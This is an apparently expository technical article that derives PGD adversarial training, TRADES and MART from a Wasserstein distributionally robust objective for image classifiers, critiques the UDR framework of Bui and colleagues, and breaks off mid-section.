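# Deriving PGD training, TRADES and related adversarial losses from a Wasserstein robust objective

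## Adversarial training and the Wasserstein robust objective

Adversarial training is a family of methods for training classifiers, usually neural networks, whose predictions stay correct when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation was developed separately, in statistics and operations research, for cases where the data a model is used on may follow a somewhat different distribution from its training data. Adversarial training alters the training examples one at a time, whereas Wasserstein robust optimisation guards against every distribution within a set distance of the training data, measured by how far the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

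Since 2017, several groups have shown that the standard adversarial losses can be derived from the Wasserstein robust objective with a suitable choice of distance and loss. It is less clear whether the derivation leads to classifiers that resist attack better or only restates existing methods.

### Adversarial examples and the projected gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the vector of class probabilities that a classifier with parameters $\theta$ outputs for an input $x$, and let $[h_\theta(x)]_y$ be the probability it gives to class $y$. The cross-entropy loss

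$$\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y) = -\log\,[h_\theta(x)]_y$$

is zero when the right class gets probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Practitioners minimise it in place of the error rate, which is a step function and has no useful gradient. A differentiable stand-in of this kind is a surrogate loss.

Ordinary training minimises the average cross-entropy over the data distribution $P$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

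$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the point in the ball where the model gives the true label the least probability. The outer minimisation is the training. The attacker is a pointwise adversary, meaning that it perturbs each example independently, by at most $\varepsilon$.

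Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x^t),y)\Big).$$

The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. Each pixel moves by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, and if the result is outside the ball, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back. These steps increase the loss; they are called "descent" because they decrease its negative. After $k$ steps, the final point is used in place of the true maximum, and the parameters are updated with an ordinary gradient step on the loss at that point. This method is called PGD training, or PGD-AT, and in its original form it trains only on the perturbed examples.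 For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

How close the attack comes to the true maximum has to be tested empirically. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the most common kind. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, they found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated point with much higher loss.

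The resulting CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is specified. The usual benchmark for pointwise robustness is AutoAttack, which *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes as an ensemble of white-box attacks, which have full knowledge of the network, and black-box attacks, which do not.

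### TRADES and MART

The drop in clean accuracy motivated TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. Reducing one can greatly increase the other. In their toy example, the label flips every $\varepsilon$ along a line, so the classifier that is always right on clean data is always wrong under attack, while a classifier that ignores its input is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

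TRADES gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$. They state the penalty for a general loss between the two outputs, with cross-entropy as the main case. For a fixed model, cross-entropy and KL differ only by a term that does not depend on $x'$, so the same $x'$ is the worst case for both.

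The inner maximisation searches for the point where the prediction changes most, whether or not the change is towards a wrong answer, because it does not use the label $y$. The attack cannot start at $x$, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise of size 0.001. Raising $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With $\beta=1$, their CIFAR-10 model reached 88.64% accuracy on clean images and 49.14% under a 20-step attack. With $\beta=6$, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. A PGD-trained model from Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% under the same attack.

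TRADES applies the same $\beta$ to every example. An experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, suggests that this is wasteful. They trained a network with PGD-AT, identified the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any attack, and retrained with those images left unperturbed. Robustness fell drastically, whereas leaving an equally large set of correctly classified images unperturbed changed it only slightly.

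Their method, MART, therefore scales the penalty by the model's doubt about the clean example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{BCE}(h_\theta(\hat x),y) + \beta\,\big(1-[h_\theta(x)]_y\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(\hat x)\big)\Big],$$

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y).$$

An image gets a tenth of the full penalty if its true class has probability 0.9, and eight tenths if that probability is 0.2. BCE, the "boosted" cross-entropy, adds a second term to the usual loss, $-\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}[h_\theta(\hat x)]_k\big)$, which grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which uses MART as one of its base methods, sets $\beta=6$.

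MART uses the same attack as PGD-AT, which searches for the point with the highest plain cross-entropy. That point may not maximise the MART loss, which has two additional terms. PGD-AT and TRADES are min-max problems, in which the attack maximises the same term that training then minimises, but MART in its original form is not. This complicates any attempt to derive all three from one objective.

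### Moving the whole distribution

All three methods give every example the same radius. Letting an attacker perturb some examples more than others requires a measure of the total change to a data set, which optimal transport provides. Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions over labelled examples $z=(x,y)$. A transport plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ follows $P$ and $z'$ follows $Q$. If $P$ is a training set with weight $1/n$ on each example, the plan specifies how each example's weight is distributed over the values of $z'$.

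The ground cost $c(z',z)$ is the price of moving one unit of weight from $z$ to $z'$. Averaging it over a plan gives the cost of the plan, and the cheapest plan defines the distance between the distributions:

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z',z)\big].$$

When $c$ is a distance, $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance of order one. When $c$ is the $p$-th power of a distance, the $p$-th root of $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance of order $p$. Much of the literature uses the term "Wasserstein" for any ground cost.

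A transport cost suits this objective because it shrinks with the size of the change. The more familiar KL divergence is unsuitable because a set of photographs and the same photographs with slightly altered pixels have no points in common, so the divergence between them is infinite however small the alteration. The ground cost also determines what the attacker can change. Sinha and colleagues make it infinite whenever $y'\neq y$, so the attacker can change only the inputs, not the labels.

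The Wasserstein robust objective is then the largest expected loss over all distributions within a budget $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ may be the cross-entropy or another loss. The attacker is now a distributional adversary, who can move some examples far and leave others alone provided the average cost stays within $\rho$.

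Part of the appeal of the Wasserstein robust objective is that it can guarantee robustness beyond the training set. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, argue this from the triangle inequality. If the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training sample, then a low worst-case loss over a budget of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ around the sample ensures a low loss on the true distribution against a pointwise adversary of radius $\varepsilon_2$. The argument is sound, but it becomes less useful as $\varepsilon_1$ grows.

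### The dual problem

A search over all distributions near $P$ looks hopeless as a computation. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that it reduces to a search over a single number. With labels fixed, their theorem reads

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell_\theta(x',y)-\lambda\,c(x',x)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

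The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of transport cost. Inside the braces, the adversary takes one example and picks the new position $x'$ that maximizes the gain in loss minus the penalty. Only the penalty limits how far $x'$ moves, since no ball confines it. The expectation averages the results over the original data, and $\lambda\rho$ adds the penalty for using the whole budget. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the adversary closer to the original examples, because fewer moves gain enough loss to offset the penalty, but it also increases $\lambda\rho$. The minimum over $\lambda$ lies where these two effects balance.

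One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Let $\varphi_\lambda(x,y)$ be the inner supremum. By definition, $\ell_\theta(x',y)\le\varphi_\lambda(x,y)+\lambda c(x',x)$ for every $x'$. Averaging both sides over any transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ with cost at most $\rho$ gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]+\lambda\rho$, so every $\lambda\ge 0$ yields an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. It is harder to prove that the best $\lambda$ makes this bound exact. Blanchet and Murthy prove this for any loss that is upper semicontinuous and has a finite average under $P$, and for any non-negative, lower semicontinuous cost that is zero only when $x'=x$. Neither condition requires convexity, which matters because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its input.

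The theorem also describes the worst case. An optimal plan moves probability mass only to points that attain the inner supremum, and if the optimal $\lambda$ is positive, the plan uses the entire budget. An optimal $\lambda$ of zero means that the budget was large enough to move every example to a point where the loss is highest.

In the dual form, each example has its own maximisation, much as in PGD training, and the examples affect one another only through the shared multiplier $\lambda$.

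### A two-point example

In this example, the training set has two points on a line with different labels, so each has its own loss function. Moving the first point to the right by $t$ raises its loss by $3t$, and moving the second to the right by $t$ raises its loss by $t$. Moves to the left lower the loss by the same amounts. The ground cost is the distance moved.

A pointwise adversary with radius 1 moves both points by 1. The losses rise by 3 and 1, and the mean loss by 2.

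A distributional adversary with $\rho=1$ may choose any displacements whose mean is at most 1, so the two displacements can total 2. Each unit of movement raises the loss three times as much at the first point as at the second, so the adversary moves the first point by 2 and leaves the second in place. The losses rise by 6 and 0, and the mean loss rises by 3.

We can use the dual to check that no other plan does better. For the first point, the inner problem is to maximise $3t-\lambda|t|$. This is unbounded if $\lambda<3$, which makes the bound infinite, and has a maximum of 0 if $\lambda\ge 3$. For the second point, the maximum of $t-\lambda|t|$ is 0 whenever $\lambda\ge 1$. So for $\lambda\ge 3$ neither inner supremum adds anything to the original mean loss, and the bound on the rise is $\lambda\rho=\lambda$. The smallest such bound is 3, at $\lambda=3$, which matches the direct calculation.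 Choosing $\lambda=4$ would give a valid but loose bound of 4.

At $\lambda=3$ the first point's objective, $3t-3t$, is zero for every $t\ge 0$, so $\lambda$ alone does not determine how far the point moves. It moves a distance of 2 because the whole budget must be used.

The distributional adversary can always do at least as much damage as the pointwise one, because moving every example by at most $\varepsilon$ keeps the average displacement within $\varepsilon$. Staib and Jegelka prove this for Wasserstein distances of every order, and show that the two adversaries are equally strong at order infinity, where the distance is the largest displacement instead of an average. The extra damage in the example comes from moving one point by twice the pointwise radius, which a transport cost that is infinite beyond $\varepsilon$ would forbid. Bai and colleagues explain that an adversary trying to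 lower accuracy would divide the budget differently, since it can move images near the decision boundary only slightly and use the rest on images farther from the boundary.

In 2017, Staib and Jegelka first connected adversarial training with the Wasserstein objective, as did Sinha and colleagues in parallel. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* that this connection covered only PGD training, not TRADES or MART.

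## Recovering PGD training, TRADES and MART from one objective

The loss in PGD training depends only on the perturbed input and its label, so it fits the Wasserstein objective easily. TRADES and MART also compare the model's prediction at the perturbed input with its prediction at the original. Bui and colleagues rewrite the objective so that it can include this comparison. They then choose a ground cost that allows the distributional adversary exactly the same perturbations as a pointwise one.

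### Why the usual objective cannot express TRADES

The Wasserstein objective averages the loss over draws from the adversary's distribution $Q$. Each draw contains a perturbed input $x'$ and a label, but not the original input $x$. The TRADES penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x'))$, depends on both inputs.

Suppose the training set consists of two images, $a$ and $b$, with the same label. The adversary could leave both unchanged or swap them by turning $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $a$. In both cases, $Q$ is the original distribution. The TRADES penalty is zero if the images are unchanged, but positive if they are swapped and the model predicts different probabilities for them. The average of a loss $\ell_\theta(x',y)$ over $Q$ is the same in both cases, so no loss of this form can reproduce the penalty.

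*Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, a 2022 paper on a related method, identifies the same obstacle and uses TRADES as its example. The obstacle is easy to miss in the dual problem because $x$ and $x'$ both appear in the inner maximisation, so the TRADES penalty can be written there. But the result would no longer be the dual of a worst case over distributions of moved examples.

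### Copying each example

Bui and colleagues replace each labelled example $(x,y)$ with a triple $z=(x,x,y)$ that contains the input twice. Let $P_\triangle$ be the distribution of these triples. The adversary may move $z$ to $z'=(x',x'',y')$ at the cost

$$c(z',z) = c_X(x',x) + \infty\cdot c_X(x'',x) + \infty\cdot \mathbf{1}\{y'\neq y\}.$$

Here $c_X$ is an ordinary cost between inputs, such as a distance. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y'\neq y\}$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, with the convention $\infty\cdot 0=0$. Moving the first copy of the input has cost $c_X$, while moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost. Any distribution within a finite budget therefore has $x''=x$ and $y'=y$ with probability 1, so the second copy keeps the original input.

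A distribution over triples that satisfies these conditions is a transport plan, meaning a joint distribution of moved and original examples in which the originals follow $P$. Copying the input therefore lets the adversary choose the whole plan, rather than only the distribution of moved examples as before. Leaving the two images in place and swapping them are now different choices, and the loss can differ between them.

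The loss may be any function $g_\theta(x',x'',y')$. Substituting $x''=x$ and $y'=y$ into the dual gives

$$\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,c_X(x',x)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Bui and colleagues call the framework Unified Distributional Robustness (UDR) and define three losses for it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{UDR-PGD:}\quad & g_\theta = \mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y)\\
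\text{UDR-TRADES:}\quad & g_\theta = \mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x)\big)\\
\text{UDR-MART:}\quad & g_\theta = \mathrm{BCE}(h_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\big(1-[h_\theta(x)]_y\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In all three, the first term depends only on the clean input, so the adversary can influence only the term with $\beta$.

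### The capped cost and the equivalence theorem

So far nothing confines $x'$ to a ball. Bui and colleagues add the ball through the ground cost, which they cap at the radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\tilde c_X(x',x)=\begin{cases}c_X(x',x) & \text{if } c_X(x',x)\le\varepsilon,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They also set the Wasserstein budget equal to the cap, $\rho=\varepsilon$, and use the same letter for both. Their first theorem is that, for every $\theta$,

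$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,\tilde c_X(x',x)\big\}\Big]\Big\} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} g_\theta(x',x,y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a pointwise adversarial loss with a fixed ball. The two sides are equal for every $\theta$, so minimising one over $\theta$ also minimises the other.

To prove the theorem, fix some $\lambda>0$ and write $D(\lambda)$ for the expression in the outer braces. A point outside the ball has infinite cost, so it contributes $-\infty$ to the supremum and drops out. For a point inside the ball, $c_X(x',x)\le\varepsilon$, and therefore

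$$\lambda\varepsilon + g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,c_X(x',x) \;=\; g_\theta(x',x,y)+\lambda\big(\varepsilon-c_X(x',x)\big)\;\ge\; g_\theta(x',x,y).$$

Taking the supremum over the ball and then averaging over $P$ shows that the dual $D(\lambda)$ is at least the pointwise loss for every positive $\lambda$.

It remains to show that the dual comes arbitrarily close. The cost is never negative, so the bracket $\varepsilon-c_X(x',x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Together the two bounds give

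$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)} g_\theta\Big]\;\le\; D(\lambda)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)} g_\theta\Big]+\lambda\varepsilon .$$

As $\lambda$ falls to 0, so does the gap $\lambda\varepsilon$. Bui and colleagues prove this second half using uniform convergence on a compact ball, but the inequality above is enough and does not need compactness.

The value $\lambda=0$ needs separate treatment because the penalty outside the ball becomes $0\cdot\infty$. If that product counts as 0, the penalty vanishes everywhere and the supremum runs over all inputs, however far away. In the two-point example with a cap and a budget of 1, the bound on the rise in mean loss is 2 for every $\lambda$ above 0 and up to 1, but it jumps to infinity at $\lambda=0$, because both losses grow without limit along the line. Bui and colleagues handle this by splitting off the case $\lambda=0$.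 A maximum over all inputs is at least as large as a maximum over the ball, so this case never gives the smaller value and the theorem stands. It does mean that the infimum may be a limit that no single $\lambda$ attains. (If $0\cdot\infty$ counts as infinity instead, the ball survives at $\lambda=0$ and the infimum is attained there.)

### Why the budget does not bind

The equivalence is easier to understand in the primal problem, where the adversary chooses a plan directly. Under the capped cost, a plan that moves any positive probability mass farther than $\varepsilon$ has infinite cost. A plan of finite cost therefore moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$, except on a set of probability zero. Each of these moves costs at most $\varepsilon$, so the average cost is also at most $\varepsilon$ and the budget adds no further constraint.

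The adversary can then pick the worst point in each ball independently, as in PGD training. The same is true for any budget larger than $\varepsilon$. Bui and colleagues state the budget as a strict inequality, which excludes a plan that moves every point by exactly $\varepsilon$, but the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the same loss by leaving a tiny fraction of the mass unmoved.

The shared multiplier $\lambda$ is the only link between examples in the dual problem. When the budget constraint does not bind, a small change in the budget leaves the optimal value unchanged, so $\lambda$ is zero and drops out. This is exactly the case that recovers the standard methods.

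The capped cost imposes the same constraint as a budget of $\varepsilon$ in the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, because a plan has finite cost exactly when its largest displacement is at most $\varepsilon$. Bui and colleagues thus use an average cost to reach the equivalence that Staib and Jegelka had already proved at order infinity for losses evaluated at the moved point. The triple extends this equivalence to losses that compare two points.

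### Duality with infinite costs

The first theorem concerns only the dual problem, so Bui and colleagues also need the primal and the dual to be equal to connect it with a worst case over distributions. They argue that Blanchet and Murthy's result does not apply directly because it requires a finite cost. Their second theorem proves the equality for losses that never exceed some number $L$.

The proof replaces the infinite transport cost beyond $\varepsilon$ with a large finite cost $n$, applies the existing duality, and lets $n$ tend to infinity. A transport plan with total cost below $\varepsilon$ can then move at most $\varepsilon/n$ of the mass outside the ball. Since the loss is assumed to be at most $L$, that mass contributes at most $L\varepsilon/n$ to the expected loss, and this contribution tends to zero. The boundedness assumption is reasonable for images, although cross-entropy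 is unbounded in general. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the network is continuous with a softmax output, its class probabilities stay above some positive number, so all three losses are bounded.

Some steps in the derivation by Bui and colleagues are loose. They delete the mass that left the ball and scale up the rest, which slightly alters the plan's starting distribution. They then show that the plan is within budget because every remaining move is shorter than $\varepsilon$, so the argument covers only a budget equal to the cap. Returning the deleted mass to its starting points would avoid both problems, since mass that doesn't move adds no cost. The intermediate cost functions also remain infinite for changes to the second copy or the label, so a theorem for finite costs does not cover them.

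The conclusion still holds. When the budget equals the cap, the primal argument and the first theorem each lead to the pointwise loss, so the two problems agree without any further duality result. A more general theorem covers smaller budgets. In *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) prove duality for arbitrary transport costs and measurable losses. The only condition is an interchangeability principle. Roughly, choosing the best point for each example and then averaging must give the same value as choosing the best plan for all the examples at once. They show that this principle is equivalent to certain measurability conditions.

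### A budget smaller than the cap

The budget matters only when it is smaller than the cap. In the two-point example, where the losses rise by 3 and 1 per unit moved, suppose that each point can move at most 1 and that the average displacement can be at most 0.5.

The two displacements can then total 1. The first point's loss rises three times as fast per unit moved, so the adversary moves that point the full distance of 1 and leaves the second in place. The losses rise by 3 and 0, and the mean loss rises by 1.5. A pointwise adversary with a radius of 0.5 has the same average displacement but moves each point by 0.5. The losses then rise by 1.5 and 0.5, and the mean loss rises by 1.

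The dual gives the same answer. For the first point, the maximum of $3t-\lambda|t|$ over $|t|\le 1$ is $3-\lambda$ if $\lambda\le 3$ and 0 otherwise. For the second point, the maximum of $t-\lambda|t|$ is $1-\lambda$ if $\lambda\le 1$ and 0 otherwise. For any $\lambda$ between 1 and 3, the bound on the rise is

$$0.5\,\lambda+\tfrac12(3-\lambda)+\tfrac12\cdot 0 = 1.5,$$

and values of $\lambda$ outside that range give a larger number.

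Repeating the calculation for other budgets, with the cap still at 1, gives:

| Budget $\rho$ | Move of first point | Move of second point | Rise in mean loss | Rise for a pointwise adversary of radius $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each extra unit of budget adds 3 to the mean loss up to a budget of 0.5, because the adversary uses it on the first point. Between 0.5 and 1, each extra unit adds only 1, because the first point has reached the cap, and above 1 extra budget adds nothing.

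The table compares adversaries with the same average displacement. A pointwise adversary with a radius equal to the cap $\varepsilon$ raises the mean loss by 2, which no row exceeds. In general, a capped distributional adversary can't raise the mean loss more than a pointwise adversary of radius $\varepsilon$, because the pointwise adversary could make all the same moves. Lowering the budget can only weaken the distributional adversary, so the capped objective with a small budget gives the model a different and easier training problem than PGD training at radius $\varepsilon$.

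### How closely the framework matches the original methods

The theorem holds for the three losses that Bui and colleagues define. Whether it also holds for PGD-AT, TRADES and MART as published depends on how closely those losses match them, which varies by method.

| Method | Term at the clean input | Term at the perturbed input | Quantity the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, original | none | CE | CE |
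| PGD-AT in UDR | CE | $\beta$ × CE | CE |
| TRADES, original | CE | $\beta$ × KL | KL |
| TRADES in UDR | CE | $\beta$ × KL, arguments exchanged | KL |
| MART, original | none | BCE plus weighted KL | CE |
| MART in UDR | BCE | weighted KL | KL |

The PGD-AT loss recovered here differs from that of Mądry and colleagues only by an added clean term. This term does not depend on $x'$, so it does not change the attack, but it does change what the model learns from. Zhang and colleagues treat a clean loss plus a penalty on the perturbed prediction's distance from the label as a separate, earlier method. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, that method reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% accuracy under a 20-step attack, about two points and one point lower, respectively, than the PGD-trained model. These were separate training runs, so the clean term may not have caused the gap.

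The theorem holds for any $g$, so we can remove the mismatch by setting $g_\theta=\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y)$, which is the original loss. Bui and colleagues drop the clean term from both PGD-AT and UDR-PGD in their experiments with WideResNet, a larger network, to match the accuracy that a public leaderboard reports for PGD-AT. Without the clean term, the second copy of the input is unnecessary, and the construction reduces to the one Sinha and colleagues used, with a cap added.

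TRADES fits the objective best because its attack maximises the same penalty that training then reduces. Zhang and colleagues state the penalty for a general loss, but their code maximises the KL divergence, as *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) notes. Later work also uses the KL divergence. *SORA* (2026), for example, puts the clean prediction first in the divergence and runs ten attack steps to maximise it.

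Bui and colleagues put the perturbed prediction first in the KL divergence. The divergence is not symmetric, so the order affects its value. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 with (0.9, 0.1) first and 0.51 with (0.5, 0.5) first. Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow either order, and the theorem covers both, so TRADES still counts as recovered. The order also matters if the penalty is cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first argument. With the perturbed prediction first, that entropy changes with $x'$, so the $x'$ that maximizes one penalty may not maximize the other.

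MART is a much looser match. Bui and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they generate its attacks differently. They maximise the KL divergence plus the boosted cross-entropy at the clean input, instead of the plain cross-entropy. The boosted cross-entropy term does not depend on $x'$, so maximising this sum over $x'$ gives the TRADES attack.

The difference is greatest on examples the model already misclassifies, which are the ones MART was designed for. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.2 at $x$. Suppose also that this probability falls to 0.05 at one point in the ball and rises to 0.7 at another. The cross-entropy is 3.0 at the first point and 0.36 at the second, so the original attack selects the first. The divergence from the clean prediction is 0.14 at the first point and 0.53 at the second, so the TRADES attack selects the second,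 where the model is right. Exchanging the arguments of the divergence does not change which point is selected. The penalty then applies to the gap between a wrong prediction and a better one nearby, and does not use the worst prediction in the ball.

The UDR version of MART also differs from the original in where it evaluates the boosted cross-entropy, which the footnote does not mention. Bui and colleagues evaluate it at the clean input and attribute that form to MART. The original evaluates it at the perturbed input, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) restates it that way. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class 0.99 at the clean input but only 0.5 at the perturbed one, with $\beta=5$. The original MART loss is about 1.42, almost all of it from the boosted cross-entropy at the perturbed input. The UDR version is about 0.10. Its only term that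 involves $x'$ has a weight of $5\times(1-0.99)=0.05$, so it does little to make a model robust if the model is already confident on clean inputs. The theorem concerns this printed formula, but the experiments may not share its weakness, since Bui and colleagues took some of their training settings from the official MART code and may have used its loss as well.

Moving the boosted cross-entropy back to $x'$ would repair half of the mismatch. The function

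$$g_\theta(x',x,y)=\mathrm{BCE}(h_\theta(x'),y)+\beta\,\big(1-[h_\theta(x)]_y\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(x')\big)$$

is a legitimate choice, and the theorem applies to it. But the theorem then describes a model trained against the maximum of this $g_\theta$ in the ball. Original MART evaluates $g_\theta$ at its own attack point $\hat x$, so its training loss is at most that maximum and may be well below it. Minimising a lower bound on the worst case does not control the worst case.

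The same reasoning excludes other methods that attack one loss and train on another. For example, adversarial logit pairing, which Zhang and colleagues contrast with TRADES, attacks the classification loss and then trains on a mixture that includes the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs. Such methods would fit the framework if $g_\theta$ were set to $-\infty$ everywhere except at the point the attack finds, but then the equivalence would be true by definition and the "worst case" would be whatever point the attack returned.

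Bui and colleagues also list adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) among the methods their framework covers. AWP adds a perturbation $v$ to the network's weights, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, and trains against the worst one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell_{\theta+v}(x',y)\Big].$$

All the examples share the same $v$. For any fixed $v$, the theorem applies to the expression inside the maximisation over $v$, but choosing $v$ does not move data, so no ground cost on inputs can represent it. This maximisation also cannot go inside the expectation as part of $g$, because each example would then get its own worst weights, which is a stronger adversary and a different method. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* makes the related point that the two maximisations "are not exchangeable",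 since $v$ depends on the whole batch. Bui and colleagues define no $g$ for AWP and include it only in their experiments.

### A common language or a restatement

Later work has often accepted the framework as presented. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) cites it, among others, for the view that the Wasserstein approach "subsumes and extends adversarial training". There is a good case for this view, because PGD-AT and TRADES came from separate lines of reasoning and the triple puts them in one problem with a loss, a ground cost and a budget that researchers can vary independently. Changing the cost yields a new version of each method. The two-point example shows that such changes can matter, since a budget below the cap produces an adversary that no fixed radius can reproduce.

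The case against begins with the proof, which uses only two facts about the cost, that it is at most $\varepsilon$ inside the ball and infinite outside. The proof assumes nothing about neural networks, and nothing about $g$ beyond what makes the expectations well defined. Any loss with an inner maximum over a ball is therefore a special case of the Wasserstein objective in this sense, so being a special case is no evidence that a loss is well designed. The ball appears in the result because Bui and colleagues wrote it into the cost. The entropic construction in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* similarly draws its perturbed examples from within the $\varepsilon$-ball.

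Bui and colleagues infer from the theorem that the UDR methods have a "richer expressiveness capacity" than the standard ones. Each UDR family does contain more objectives, but the theorem shows only that one member matches the standard objective, which is no reason to expect the others to train more robust classifiers. The usual evaluations also do not test the distributional claim directly. Bai and colleagues observed in 2023 that even papers that motivated their training with a distributional threat had so far used classical pointwise attacks. The main white-box tests in Bui and colleagues' paper, including AutoAttack, are also pointwise.

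The sceptical reading of the theorem is the stronger one. The triple adds something real, because TRADES has no counterpart among worst cases over distributions without it, but the capped cost mainly restates the pointwise constraint. Any practical advantage has to come from objectives that the equivalence doesn't cover. With a hard cap at $\varepsilon$, the adversary can't be stronger than the pointwise one, whatever the budget. A stronger adversary requires a finite transport cost for at least some moves longer than $\varepsilon$. Bui and colleagues' training algorithm introduces such a cost by replacing the jump to infinity at the edge of the ball with a steep but finite increase.

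## Replacing the fixed perturbation ball with a learned penalty

PGD training projects perturbed examples back into the $\varepsilon$-ball. The UDR algorithm instead penalises the adversary for distance, and adjusts the penalty during training according to how far the examples in each batch moved on average. Bui and colleagues attribute the robustness gains of their methods to this change.

### The smoothed cost

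Gradient ascent cannot use an infinite cost, so the algorithm smooths the capped cost beyond the edge of the ball:

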